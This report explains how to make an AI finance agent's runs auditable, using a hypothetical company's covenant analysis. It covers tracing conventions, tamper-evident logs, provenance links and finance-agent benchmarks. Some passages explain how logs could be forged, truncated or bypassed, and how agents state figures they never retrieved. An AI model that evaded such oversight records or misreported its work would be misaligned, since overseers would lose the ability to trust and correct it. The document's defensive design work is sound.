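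### What OpenTelemetry covers

In OpenTelemetry, a span is one timed operation and a trace is the tree of spans for one task. Greptime (2026), a database vendor's blog, notes that tracing already had spans for web requests and database queries but none for invoking an agent. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines one, and the project's list of operations also includes calling a model, executing a tool and retrieving documents.

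The default settings suit engineers better than auditors. In an April 2026 version of the agent conventions, the standing instructions and the messages sent to the model are "opt-in", so software records them only if someone turns this on. With the defaults, Tarnbeck would know which model its agent called and how many tokens the call used, but it would not have the text of the prompt. This is a sensible precaution, since prompts often contain personal or confidential data. The conventions also let software shorten messages before storing them. To keep the full text, Tarnbeck would have to change these settings before the first run.

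Another monitoring habit is sampling, which means keeping only some traces. A web shop with millions of requests a day can learn what it needs from one in a hundred, but a board needs every trace because its lenders may ask about any run. The conventions list the fields that software should supply at the start of a span to help with sampling decisions, so Tarnbeck's IT staff should check that nobody has applied the usual sampling rate to the board-paper agent.

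OpenTelemetry's generative AI list has no fields for approvals, retries or protection against tampering. It has fields for an evaluator's score and explanation, but a score of 4.0 for relevance does not show that the finance director accepted the forecast. Tarnbeck can add its own fields, but an outside auditor's software won't recognise them.

The vocabulary is also unfinished, and OpenTelemetry labels it "Development". *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved it to a separate repository in June 2026 and had not officially released a version from there by 21 August. Field names may therefore change during the life of Tarnbeck's loan. The company should store the version of the conventions with each log, so that people can still interpret the log years later.

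### Changes between runs

Suppose someone rewrote the standing instructions on the evening before run 19 so that the agent reported leverage after add-backs instead of before. The log of the run would record "version 2", but not who wrote that version, who approved it or why.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a chronological, tamper-evident record of what an organisation did to a model over its whole life, from the training data to deployment and monitoring. This audit trail logs approvals, waivers and sign-offs as separate events, with their reasons and scope. It also versions prompts, tool definitions and safety policies, and records who made every change and when.

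To show the need for it, Ojewale and colleagues describe a hypothetical bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's investigators have to establish which version of the model was live, which prompt templates and settings it used, whether anyone had applied an emergency fix, and who authorised the change. They say that at many organisations these facts are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

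The audit trail also has to span several companies, because no single organisation controls a model's whole lifecycle. Tarnbeck didn't train the model and can't say what data went into it, but it can record which version it chose, which channel it bought access through, what the vendor's documentation contained at the time and who at Tarnbeck owns the system.

This kind of audit trail does not replace the run log. Nian and colleagues observe that it records events concerning the model, such as the start of fine-tuning or the end of a deployment, and not the agent's tool calls, retries and fallbacks. Tarnbeck needs both, and the version numbers in the run log should point to entries in the audit trail.

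### Five dimensions of an auditable run

*Auditable Agents* offers a way to judge whether a log is good enough for an audit. An audit should end in a verdict that states the action, its context, whether it complied with a rule, who was responsible and how well the evidence is protected. Nian and colleagues assess the log on one dimension for each part of that verdict, using two metrics per dimension.

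| Dimension | Auditor's question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Action coverage rate: share of relevant actions that appear in the log. Record fidelity: average share of the necessary fields that survive for each logged action |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Lifecycle phase coverage: share of the run's phases that the log shows. Gap burden: total length of the missing phases, in steps or time |
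| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Structural policy decidability rate: share of rules that the log can settle. Audit detection latency: time between a violation and the moment the log reveals it |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Attribution completeness: share of actions with a full chain of responsibility. Attribution chain depth: average number of links recovered |
| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the log? | Integrity strength: a level from 0 to 3. Verification cost: time needed to check the whole log |

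Take the run with 400 tool calls, and say that an auditor needs five fields to reconstruct each one: tool, arguments, result, time and caller. If the log has an entry for every call but keeps only the tool and the time, the two metrics for action recoverability diverge:

action coverage rate = 400 / 400 = 1

record fidelity = 2 / 5 = 0.4

A supplier could truthfully advertise this log as covering 100% of the agent's actions.

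Lifecycle coverage concerns what happened around the agent's actions. Suppose the agent first drafted a paper without the add-back, a check in the harness rejected it, and the agent then produced the version with 2.86. If the log omits the rejected draft, the run appears to have had no errors. Phase coverage could still be 0.9, with nine of ten phases recorded. The gap burden exists because that figure would be the same whether the missing phase lasted one step or a thousand. When a phase is missing from the log, a reader also can't tell whether it occurred at all. Nian and colleagues suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase may be needed, but leave this as an open problem.

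The chain of responsibility for the ledger query runs from the ledger tool to the agent, then to the finance director who gave the agent the task, and then to the non-executive who asked about weak demand. A log that stops at the agent omits the finance director and the non-executive.

Under the formal definition, a run is auditable if seven of the ten metrics reach thresholds the company has set. The definition leaves out the other three (detection latency, chain depth and verification cost) because they describe how convenient an audit would be. The paper has no method for choosing the thresholds. By convention, a company without any written rules scores a perfect 1 on decidability, because it has no rules that can't be decided from its log. A board that receives a good score should therefore ask which rules the score covers.

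Another practical difficulty is that nobody can calculate the coverage rate from the log alone, because its denominator includes every relevant action, even those missing from the log.

### How one missing field defeats a rule

Tarnbeck has a rule that no forecast enters a board paper without the finance director's approval. To check whether the rule was followed, an auditor has to know which forecast is in the paper, when it went in, which forecast was approved, who approved it and when.

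Suppose the developers recorded approvals as "approved: yes, 14:40", without the approver's identity. Either an analyst or the finance director could have clicked the button. Nobody could tell from the log whether Tarnbeck followed the rule for any board paper the agent has helped to write, however many events the log contained. The same omission would make it impossible to check compliance with other rules, such as one that requires two people to approve an add-back or one that forbids people to approve their own work.

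Nian and colleagues state this as a proposition. A rule π needs a set of fields F, and only certain steps of the run, the set S, could supply them. If at least one field in F is missing from the log for every step in S, then:

π(log) = undecidable

The proof is short. Deciding whether the rule was followed requires all the fields in F, but the log contains only those that survive from the steps in S, and one required field is missing. Nian and colleagues concede that the result isn't deep, and it depends on an accurate list of required fields. For example, if the paper contains the fourth version of the forecast and the only approval on file is for the third, an auditor can find a violation without knowing who gave the approval.

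"Undecidable" here means that the log alone cannot settle the matter. The finance director may have an email that does, and an auditor would accept it as evidence, but somebody has to search for such an email for every disputed paper.

The proposition applies only to what the paper calls structural rules, which a program can check from recorded fields. "The paper must give a fair picture of the risks" is not a structural rule, because a program could not check it even if more fields were recorded.

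A company can avoid undecidable cases by checking the rule when the agent acts. If the document system won't insert a forecast until it has a complete approval record for that exact version, it enforces the rule and saves the evidence in one step.

### Evidence from existing systems

Nian and colleagues tested three tools of their own to find out how large the gap is and whether companies can close it. One of these, a scanner called Agent Audit, searched the code of six open-source agent projects, including the software-writing agents OpenHands and SWE-agent. It reported 617 security findings and rated 269 of them critical. Of all the findings, 64% concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it.

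The paper uses its 617 security findings as a proxy for auditability, arguing that an insecure system is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, but a tool can accept dangerous input and still log it perfectly. Many of the findings may also be false alarms. Only 134 fell into the scanner's highest confidence tier, and a later version of the scanner classed 615 of its 680 findings on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, as likely false positives. None of the projects was a commercial finance system, so the findings are weak evidence about any product that Tarnbeck might buy.

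Aegis, the second tool, intercepts each tool call before it executes, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes a signed record. In a test of 1,000 consecutive calls, this added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of the calls. At the median, a run of 400 calls would take about 3.3 seconds longer. A single response from the model takes between 1 and 30 seconds, so the delay is no reason to leave the records out. These figures do not include the time a person spends reviewing a held call, or the cost of storage.

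Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks that its developers selected, and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It recorded which component executed a call but not the full chain back to the person who started the task, so Tarnbeck's auditor would not always be able to tell from its records whose question led to the ledger query.

The third tool attributes passages of the final text to individual agents when no log survives. Its success rates were over 80% under favourable conditions. When the researchers removed everything that identified the agents, the rate fell to between 21% and 24%, although the methods they compared it with reached 4% at most. Tarnbeck has one agent, so it would gain almost nothing from learning which agent wrote the paper.

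### How to make changes visible

Of the existing approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed, only two had any protection against undetected edits to the log. Their scale for integrity strength has four levels:

- Level 0: anyone with access can change an entry without trace.
- Level 1: the storage is append-only, so it accepts new entries and refuses to delete or reorder old ones.
- Level 2: the entries form a hash chain.
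- Level 3: somebody signs the entries, or batches of them, digitally.

Append-only storage depends on whoever administers it, because an administrator may be able to switch the restriction off. A hash chain doesn't prevent changes but makes them detectable. The program computes each record's hash from the record's own content together with the hash of the record before it:

hash(4) = H(record 4, hash(3))

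hash(5) = H(record 5, hash(4))

H is a standard function such as SHA-256, which turns any amount of data into a string of 64 characters. Changing a single digit of the input produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that produce the same string.

If someone changes the result in event 4 from 50m to 47m, the hash of event 4 no longer matches its content. If they compute a new hash for event 4, the new hash doesn't match the value that went into event 5. To hide the change, they would have to recompute every later hash up to the end of the log.

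A digital signature makes that harder. The signer creates it with a private key, and anyone can verify it with the matching public key. An intruder without the private key can recompute the hashes but can't sign them. Aegis combines hashing with digital signatures, so it reaches level 3.

These measures have to be in place from the first event. Signing an old log protects it afterwards but cannot show that nobody altered it earlier.

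### What a valid chain can hide

A log can pass all of these checks and still mislead an auditor because events are missing. If the last 60 events of a 400-event run are deleted, the first 340 still form an unbroken chain. Ending each run with an event that records the total number of events would reveal this deletion, but not the deletion of a whole run. Numbering runs consecutively would reveal a missing run, unless it was the latest.

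Whoever holds the keys can forge a valid chain. If the finance department controls both the storage and the private key, one of its staff can change event 4, then recompute and re-sign events 5 to 400 within seconds. The new log passes every check that the old one did, and its signatures help very little when the signer is the person under suspicion.

The most basic gap is an event that never reached the log. Khatchadourian (2026) created such gaps on purpose in *DFAH-Bench*, a benchmark for financial agents. Two small language models, Qwen 3.5 and Granite 4.1 3B, each worked through eight invented reconciliation cases three times, for a total of 48 runs. In four cases the agent had to fetch the ledger, statement and tolerance values with read-only tools, and in the other four the prompt already contained them.

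The software kept two records of every run. The dispatcher, which executes the tool calls, recorded each call as it finished, and a component called the adapter then built the log. Khatchadourian left the dispatcher's record unchanged and prepared three versions of the adapter's log: one intact, one without the first call and one without any calls. This gave 144 views of the same 48 runs.

The usual test of a log like this is agreement, the share of repeated runs that follow the most common path. Agreement was perfect both before and after the deletions, because the same calls were missing from all three repeats of a case. Every log also passed a format check, since an empty list of calls is a valid list. A check for mandatory tool names detected the deletions in the 24 runs where tools were compulsory but missed them in the other 24.

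Comparing the log with the dispatcher's record caught all 48 damaged logs in each set and raised no false alarms on the intact ones. This simple check worked because a second component had recorded the same events before the loss occurred.

However, both records came from the same process, so a fault affecting both would have gone unnoticed. Khatchadourian notes that nobody has yet tested the method with an independent observer. The experiment also does not show how often calls go missing from real logs.

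Tarnbeck could get a more independent comparison from the ledger, whose database can keep its own list of queries using different software and administrators from the log. If the agent has its own database account, an internal auditor can count that account's queries and compare them with the log. The count also gives the denominator for the coverage rate. Queries that match no logged run would suggest that somebody had used the agent outside the harness. The comparison would not detect the use of other tools, such as the finance director pasting the accounts into a public chatbot at home.

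### Who should keep the log

The board uses the log to check management's work, but the people who would normally look after the log are part of management. The finance department is the worst choice because it asked the question, ran the agent and edited the answer. The IT department is somewhat better, although in many companies it reports to the finance director.

The model's vendor is outside Tarnbeck's management, but it sees only what passes through the model, deletes data on its own schedule and has something to lose if its model caused the error. The external auditor is independent of both, but if it hosted the log, it would later have to audit records it had kept itself.

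Internal audit is usually the best candidate, because it reports its findings to the audit committee, a group of mainly non-executive directors. But the finance director or chief executive may still decide its budget and its staff's careers.

Control of the log can be split between departments. The harness can have permission to add events but not to change them. IT can run the storage without access to the private key, and internal audit can control the key without being able to write to the storage. Forging the log would then require at least two departments. Finance staff need to read the log to find and correct errors. Deletion during the company's retention period could require the audit committee's consent.

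The system that numbers the runs should also be outside the finance department's control. If the finance director ran the agent five times on the covenant question, the system might number those runs 17 to 21. If the board paper then included a note that it was based on run 19, one of five on that question, the directors would know they could ask for the other four answers.

A company of Tarnbeck's size may have no internal audit department. In that case, the harness could email the latest hash to the chair of the audit committee at the end of every run. The chair only needs to keep the email in an account that Tarnbeck's staff cannot reach. If the lenders' dispute goes to court, an expert can recompute the hash from the log and compare it with the emailed one. The two would not match if someone had rewritten event 4, cut off the end of the log or rebuilt the whole chain after the email was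 sent. The comparison would not detect changes made before the email or events that nobody logged.

The directors should not be able to edit the log either, since it may become evidence about their own conduct. A chair who holds only the log's hash can detect a change to the log but cannot make one.

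## Tracing each figure and claim to its source

A protected log of run 19 records that Tarnbeck's agent queried the ledger and used the calculator, but it links each step only to the one that triggered it. So a director who reads "2.86" in the paper still has to find the handful of events, out of 400, that produced it. Provenance adds the missing link by documenting the chain from a figure or claim back to the data and calculations that produced it.

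### Building the chain

The chain starts with versioned source data. The ledger returned 50m on 12 May 2026, but the accountants later restated the year, so "the Tarnbeck ledger" could refer to either of two figures. Each saved result therefore needs a note of the ledger version it came from. Documents need versions too, since lenders amend loan agreements and a seller can replace a file in the data room overnight. *FORCE-Bench* (Pauli, Panda and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft test of finance agents, handles a similar problem by including "as of" dates in some of its questions about a simulated company's accounts.

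Figures also need agreed definitions. Tarnbeck's EBITDA is 50m with the restructuring add-back and 47m without it, and the loan agreement may define the term in a third way. The finance department can give each measure its own name, such as "covenant EBITDA, version 3", and record its formula, the accounts it draws on, the clause it follows and the person who approved it. If the ledger tool accepts only these names, the agent can't make an ambiguous query for "EBITDA".

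The definition of a ratio can determine whether a company is above or below a limit. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026), a benchmark run by a company that tests AI models, includes an example answer about the US health insurer Centene. Insurers like Centene owe rebates if they spend too little of their premiums on medical care, and the minimum for much of Centene's business is 85%. In 2020 Centene spent 86.2% of its premium revenue on care, but the ratio would be 83.1% if the divisor also included service revenue. Regulators apply the rule to individual plans, not to the whole company, so these figures only illustrate the effect of changing the divisor.

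The calculation should run in saved code or a formula, because a language model can generate the text "200 / 70 = 2.86" without any program having done the division. The answer may be right, but a reviewer would have to redo the division by hand to check it. When code or a formula produces the result, the log has the formula, the inputs and the result, and anyone can rerun the calculation with one input changed.

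Each figure in the paper needs a link to the result it came from. One way to do this is to have the model write a reference, such as "result of event 9", in place of the figure. The harness then replaces the reference with 2.86 and attaches the link. Any figure the model types itself is easy to spot because it has no link. The model can still refer to the wrong event, so this method prevents invented figures better than misplaced ones. The links also have to stay accurate when people edit the paper. If the finance director types 2.8 over 2.86, the document system should mark the new figure as his.

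Claims made in words are harder to link to a source than numbers. The phrase "in line with the loan agreement" needs a link to a specific clause, and then somebody has to judge whether the clause supports the claim.

### A common vocabulary

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published PROV, a vocabulary for such chains, in 2013. It has three basic terms. An entity is a thing such as a figure, a file or a document. An activity happens over time and uses or generates entities. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software that bears some responsibility for an activity, so the finance director and Tarnbeck's software are both agents in PROV.

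In these terms, part of the history of 2.86 looks like this:

- The division (activity) generated 2.86 (entity).
- The division used net debt of 200m, Tarnbeck's 50m and Osmere's 20m (entities).
- The ledger query (activity) generated the 50m.
- The finance director (agent) was responsible for including the add-back (activity).

A shared vocabulary lets the ledger, the harness and the document system exchange these statements even if different suppliers built the systems. PROV does not establish whether the add-back was allowed, but if the chain shows the add-back as a separate step, a reader can at least question it.

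### The add-back when earnings fall

The non-executive director asked what would happen if demand weakened. Suppose the agent tests a 15% fall in EBITDA, with net debt unchanged at 200m.

| | With the 3m add-back | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Combined EBITDA today | 70m | 67m |
| Leverage today | 2.86 | 2.99 |
| EBITDA after a 15% fall | 59.5m | 56.95m |
| Leverage after the fall | 200 / 59.5 = 3.36 | 200 / 56.95 = 3.51 |
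| Covenant cap of 3.5 | Holds | Breached |

The group complies with the covenant on today's earnings with or without the add-back, so a reviewer who looked only at the base case might reasonably let the add-back pass. EBITDA can fall by 18.4% before the group breaches the covenant if the add-back is included, but by only 14.7% if it is excluded. For a 15% fall, the answer to the director's question therefore depends entirely on whether the lenders accept the add-back of 3m of restructuring costs.

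The board paper might contain this sentence: "Leverage would rise to 3.36, within the covenant (sources: Tarnbeck ledger, loan agreement)." The agent did open both sources. The ledger returns 50m, and the agreement sets a cap of 3.5. A director who checked both would find that the numbers match and have no reason to suspect a problem.

The provenance of the same figure looks different:

3.36 = 200 / 59.5

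59.5 = 70 × (1 − 0.15)

70 = 50 + 20

50 = 47 + 3

The last line contains a decision by management, so the 3 should link separately to the clause that permits it and the person who approved it. Suppose the clause allows one-off costs only with the lenders' written consent. If Tarnbeck has no consent on file, the link is empty, and the directors can see this before they vote instead of hearing it from the lenders six months after the purchase. Because the formula was saved, the finance team can replace 50 with 47 and get 3.51 within seconds.

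The saved formula also shows that the table removes the 3m before applying the 15% fall. An analyst who applied the fall first and then took 3m off the resulting 59.5m would get EBITDA of 56.5m and leverage of 3.54. Both methods show a covenant breach, but a lender and a borrower who had calculated separately could spend a morning finding out why their results differed.

Provenance can't show the board whether the lenders would be right to reject the add-back, which is a matter for a lawyer, or how likely a 15% fall is. It also can't extend beyond the information the company has. Osmere's 20m comes from a document that the seller prepared, and the seller may have added back costs of its own. Unless the data room includes the accounts behind that document, the figure can't be traced further, and the paper should include that limitation.

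### Building the links after the run

Many agents don't attach links as they work. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes software that reconstructs these links from the record of a session. The software runs alongside an unmodified agent, and its developers tried it on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

1. Codex notifies the software when a session starts, when the user sends a prompt, and before and after tool calls. Since these notices can miss some calls, LEDGER also copies the full transcript.
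2. A conventional program converts the transcript into trace records, such as a message or a tool call with its result. It flags rows it can't recognise instead of dropping them.
3. A language model, the tracer, groups the records into evidence nodes. One node might hold a command and its output. Files, tables and plots get nodes of their own.
4. The tracer groups the evidence nodes into workflow nodes, which represent phases of the work: context, planning, inspection, execution, validation and the final claim.
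5. The tracer connects the nodes with labelled links. The six labels are "frames", "uses", "produces", "informs", "checked by" and "supports".

A reviewer starts with a claim, follows the "supports" links back to a table or calculation, and opens the original records behind it. In the Tarnbeck paper, the reviewer might go from "the covenant holds" to the calculator's result, then to the ledger query and the clause.

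Kim and colleagues demonstrate the system on two sessions. In one, the agent cleaned a dataset of hourly air-quality readings and reported the typical daily pattern of pollution. The graph linked that pattern to a plot and tables, and linked those to the script that made them. It also showed that the script had failed at first because a software component was missing and that the agent had repaired it, which a reader could not have learned from the finished report alone.

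In the other session, the agent added a route-finding function to NetworkX, a Python library. After the function passed its tests, the agent looked up how the library handled missing points on a route, added a safeguard and wrote a test for it. The finished code contains all of this as one function, and the closing message reports one passing test run, but a reviewer can see from the graph which test covered which behaviour. A board paper could separate its checks in the same way, because checking that 200 divided by 70 is 2.86 doesn't establish that 70 is the right divisor.

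These are demonstrations by the system's own developers. Kim and colleagues did not measure whether the graph helped reviewers find more errors or work faster, or how many of its links were correct. They also did not test whether the tracer would build the same graph twice from one session, which they leave to future work. They acknowledge that everything built on the trace records is an interpretation that can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, so the screen also gives reviewers access to the original records.

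That is a serious limitation for Tarnbeck, because a mistaken "supports" link between the loan agreement and the sentence about the add-back would look exactly like a correct one. Kim and colleagues recommend replacing the tracer's guesses with recorded links wherever possible. If the harness inserts the numbers, Tarnbeck could record a link for every figure and use a tracer only for claims in prose. A person could then check the few claims that matter to the vote.

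### Measuring evidence support

Once claims have links, a company can ask how many of them hold up. Evidence support means that a claim in the output follows from the material the agent had in that run. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, gives a simple measure for it:

F = (1 / |C|) × Σ 1{g(c, E) = supported}

C is the set of checkable claims in the output, and |C| is their number. E is the evidence saved from the run. The term in braces is 1 if E supports claim c under the rule g and 0 if it doesn't, and the sum runs over all the claims. F is the share of checkable claims that the evidence supports. If a board paper makes 20 checkable claims and the evidence supports 19, F is 0.95.

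Nearly all the difficulty is in g. A crude rule would check whether the claim's names and numbers appear in the evidence. Khatchadourian objects that matching them does not establish whether a value is above or below a limit. "Leverage of 3.36 is below the cap of 3.5" and "leverage of 3.36 is above the cap of 3.5" contain the same two figures, so the rule would pass both. It would also reject a correct paraphrase that shared too few words with its source. To judge the claim, g needs the value, the limit, their units and the dates they apply to.

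A checker that allows for rounding by tolerating differences of 1% would also miss the breach in the table above, because it would treat 3.51 as equal to 3.5. The measure gives every claim the same weight, so a paper with a single unsupported claim could score 0.95 whether that claim is a misspelt street name or the statement that the covenant holds.

Khatchadourian presents the formula as a target and did not validate a way to apply it. He had 2,957 recorded runs of financial agents but could not calculate F for them, because the logs did not consistently keep the tools' results and in some cases the software had replaced the results with empty lists. The logs' "faithfulness_score" field only recorded whether the agent's answer matched a label that the test's creator had assigned. If Tarnbeck's vendor quotes a faithfulness score, the board should find out what it measures. Khatchadourian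 also says that a run without checkable claims or saved evidence should get no score rather than a perfect one, which would be misleading.

*AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark from NashNova Research, comes closer to a working version. Its evaluator splits an answer into individual claims and checks each against the record of the run. It counts tool results, retrieved text and calculations as evidence, but not the agent's own plans and restatements. If that evidence is missing or contradictory, it looks for other sources. It then sorts each claim into one of four groups.

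| Outcome | Does the run's record support it? | What does the wider evidence show? | Possible example at Tarnbeck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Yes | Any result | EBITDA of 50m, as the ledger returned |
| Verified but ungrounded | No | It is true | A cap of 3.5, when the agent never opened the loan agreement |
| Unverified | No | Too little to decide | "Pump demand usually recovers within a year" |
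| Hallucinated | No | It is false | A cap of 4.0, when the agent never opened the loan agreement |

The distinction between unsupported and false claims matters because between 43% and 91% of the claims that lacked support in the run were correct. A checker that called them all hallucinations would raise many false alarms. An auditor would still object to the correct ones, because an agent that gets the cap right without opening the agreement may get it wrong after the lenders amend it.

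A grounded claim can also be false, for example if the ledger contains a clerk's mistake. *AgenticFinBench* can catch some errors inherited from a source by checking official documents. That check doesn't work for an unpublished ledger, so Tarnbeck's internal auditor would have to compare the ledger with invoices and bank statements.

### How often agents get the analysis wrong

The most detailed recent results come from Vals AI's final table for Finance Agent v2, dated 29 October 2026. A newer version of the benchmark has since replaced v2. The agents answer questions about public company filings, using a search tool, a calculator and a few other programs. Some facts in each answer are "dealbreakers", and an agent that gets one wrong scores zero on that question. Otherwise it earns partial credit.

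Google's Gemini 4 Argon came first with 65.4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 58.9% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 53.5%. For the share of answers that were completely correct, Vals AI gives the best score as 50.9% in one place and 55.8% in another, so even the leading agent made a mistake or omitted something in nearly half of its answers.

The scores vary a lot by type of work. The table shows the best score any model achieved in each of four of the nine categories.

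| Category | Best score | Nearest task at Tarnbeck |
|---|---|---|
| General quantitative analysis | 81.8% | Finding debt and earnings and dividing one by the other |
| Adjustments | 60.5% | Deciding whether 3m of restructuring costs belongs in EBITDA |
| Precedents | 49.8% | Comparing Osmere's price with those of earlier acquisitions |
| Financial modelling | 34.5% | Building the forecast |

Agents are thus much better at computing a leverage ratio than at deciding what goes into it. Tarnbeck's decision about the add-back may be harder than the benchmark suggests, because its lenders and managers disagree about the right answer, whereas Vals AI includes only questions with a single unambiguous answer.

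*BIGFINANCEBENCH* (Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern by grading the working as well as the answer. One of its 928 questions asks whether the software company Dayforce overstates its adjusted operating profit if the cost of developing software counts as a real expense. The answer is yes, because counting that cost lowers the profit by $90.1m, from $410.5m to $320.4m. The question's marking scheme has 30 lines, covering the year, each adjustment and the final subtraction.

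The best of ten agents earned 58.8% of the available points, and none got more than 45% of the final answers right. Much of the difference between agents came from finding the right figures and applying the right definitions. Agents that did both perfectly then scored fairly similarly on the calculations. A reviewer with an hour for the Tarnbeck paper therefore has reason to spend most of it checking where the 50m came from and little of it checking the division.

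Correct final answers also did not always come with good working. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 8.7 percentage points higher than the smaller Gemini 3 Flash on final answers but 2.3 points lower on the full marking scheme.

These scores don't measure error rates in everyday work. Wang and colleagues accepted a question only if existing agents had failed it, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. Language models graded the answers in both benchmarks. The scores alone also can't show a trend. Bigeard, Nashold and colleagues (2025) reported in *Finance Agent Benchmark* that the best models struggled to exceed 50% on an earlier version of the Vals AI test, but the later version has harder questions and stricter grading.

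Some results come from companies with a product to sell. *FrontierFinance* (Zhang, 2026) tested agents on 220 investment-research questions. The in-house system of Zhang's employer, Samaya AI, came first with 56.0%, ahead of Claude Fable 5 with 49.2%. Microsoft's FORCE-Bench also ranks Microsoft's own finance agent first. However, FORCE-Bench is the closest of these tests to Tarnbeck's ledger query, because 100 of its 251 questions require the agent to look up customer and supplier balances in a company's accounting system. On those questions, Microsoft's agent scored 0.77 out of 1 for accuracy and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.67.

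The competing agents ran with a low reasoning setting and had 60 seconds per question. Pauli and colleagues found that this limit reduced GPT-5.5's accuracy by 0.26, and they report two different accuracy scores, 0.56 and 0.27, for Claude Opus 4.7 under the limit. A finance team with two weeks before a board meeting has no reason to impose such a limit, so the gap between the products is little help in deciding which one Tarnbeck should buy.

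### How reliable the citations are

FORCE-Bench also scores citations, and the four agents it tested scored between 0.59 and 0.79. When writing a company profile, one of the tasks, all four scored at least 0.99. But the score measures whether an answer names a source or gives a link, not whether the source supports the claim, so the sentence about leverage of 3.36 could earn full marks.

A separate groundedness score does compare the answer with the retrieved material. Microsoft's agent scored 0.76, and the other three scored between 0.33 and 0.53. Pauli and colleagues warn that the records of the other agents' sources were limited or not comparable, so part of the gap may reflect missing records rather than unsupported claims.

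*AgenticFinBench* shows how much fact-checking can change a ranking. It tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 230 real user requests, mostly in Chinese, each with its own marking scheme. The combination that scored highest on the marking schemes alone lost 7.58 points and fell to fourth place once the evaluator checked its individual claims.

The harness also had more effect than the model on how often agents made true claims without evidence from the run. In a comparison of three models in three harnesses, differences between harnesses accounted for 28.6% of the variation in this rate, and differences between models for 8.8%. If Tarnbeck's agent keeps stating the covenant cap without opening the loan agreement, the finance department should probably change the harness before it pays for a different model.

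## Making simulated scenarios checkable

The leverage figure of 3.36 depends on an assumed 15% fall in EBITDA. Nobody can trace that fall to a ledger, because it hasn't happened. Either a person or the agent chose 15%. To check the forecast, a director has to know which parts of it a program calculated and which parts a person or the agent chose.

### Three tasks in one question

To answer the non-executive director's question about weaker demand, the agent first had to choose scenarios, such as a recession that cuts pump orders or the loss of Osmere's largest customer. It then had to set assumptions for each scenario, including how far orders would fall and how much the group could cut costs in response. Finally, it had to pass those assumptions to the scenario model, which calculated EBITDA and leverage.

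An internal auditor can verify the computed outcomes by rerunning the scenario model on the same inputs. This confirms that the program gave that answer but not that its formulas are right, so the auditor should also work through a simple case by hand. Recalculation can't verify the scenarios or the assumptions. An assumed 15% fall, for example, is not yet true or false when the board votes. Past recessions and the current order book can make it more or less reasonable, and someone has to be able to defend it to the board.

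Each assumption therefore needs a named owner. *The AQuA Book* (2025), the UK government's guide to producing good analysis, divides responsibility among four roles, which Best Practice and Impact's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists as commissioner, analyst, assurer and approver. At Tarnbeck, the non-executive director commissioned the work, internal audit could assure it, and the finance director would approve it. The agent does most of the analyst's work but can't be held accountable for a judgement, so a member of the finance team should own every assumption it proposes. Best Practice and Impact adds that complete logs help analysts push back against unrealistic demands, which could matter to a junior analyst whose finance director wants the deal.

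### A design that others can check

*LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline* (Soleimani, 2025) describes a system that keeps the loss calculation separate from the language model. In runs from August 2026, reported in the updated paper, a model wrote recession scenarios for the G7 economies, and a conventional program calculated the resulting losses on two investment portfolios. The system also saved hashes of the prompts, responses, data and results, so a reader can trace any published figure to a fixed set of files.

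Tarnbeck could use the same division of work. The agent would propose scenarios and inputs, and a separate program would do all the calculations. The finance team would keep the inputs in an assumptions register like this one:

| Assumption | Value | Source | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected EBITDA | 70m | Ledger and data room, plus a judgement that next year will match this year | Financial controller |
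| Standard deviation of EBITDA | 10m | Judgement, based on past forecast errors | Finance director |
| Shape of the distribution | Normal | Judgement, for simplicity | Finance director |
| Net debt | 200m, whatever happens to EBITDA | Judgement, for simplicity | Treasurer |
| Covenant cap | 3.5 times | Loan agreement | General counsel |

The program should read its inputs directly from the register. Otherwise the board paper could state one assumption while the calculation used another. Soleimani found similar contradictions in 89.5% of the scenarios from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. In these scenarios, the stated change in growth, inflation or interest rates differed by more than half a percentage point from the change implied by the model's own figures. An automatic comparison found the contradictions, which an analyst would not have noticed by reading the scenarios. GPT-5.6-luna,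 a newer OpenAI model, made no such errors.

The UK Financial Reporting Council's non-mandatory *Guidance on the Going Concern Basis of Accounting and Related Reporting* (2025) advises directors to document the significant judgements and assumptions behind their assessment of whether a company can stay in business. These should usually match the ones in other forward-looking parts of the accounts, which provides another useful check. If Tarnbeck's finance team assumed 2% growth when valuing goodwill and 5% when testing the covenant, a director could reasonably ask why.

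The simulation program should be under version control, a system that stores every version of the code. If the log of a run includes the version number, a reviewer can run exactly the same program a year later.

The last part of the design is a log of every scenario the agent tried. It records each scenario's inputs and result, whether the scenario appeared in the board paper and, if not, why. The harness can write most of the log automatically, because each scenario requires a call to the scenario model, but a person should add the reason for leaving a scenario out.

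### The probability of a breach

The group breaches its covenant if EBITDA falls below 57.1m. To estimate how likely this is, the finance team has to assume how EBITDA might vary around the expected 70m. Suppose it assumes a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve in which results far from the average are rare. The standard deviation, σ, sets the width of the curve, and about two-thirds of results fall within one standard deviation of the average. The probability of a breach is then:

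P(breach) = Φ((57.1 − 70) / σ)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point.

| Standard deviation | Distance from 70m to 57.1m, in standard deviations | Probability of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 8m | 1.61 | 5% |
| 10m | 1.29 | 10% |
| 12m | 1.07 | 14% |

All three rows use the same ledger, loan agreement and formula, but the probability in the last row is more than twice that in the first. An auditor could confirm every number in the table and still not know which probability to rely on.

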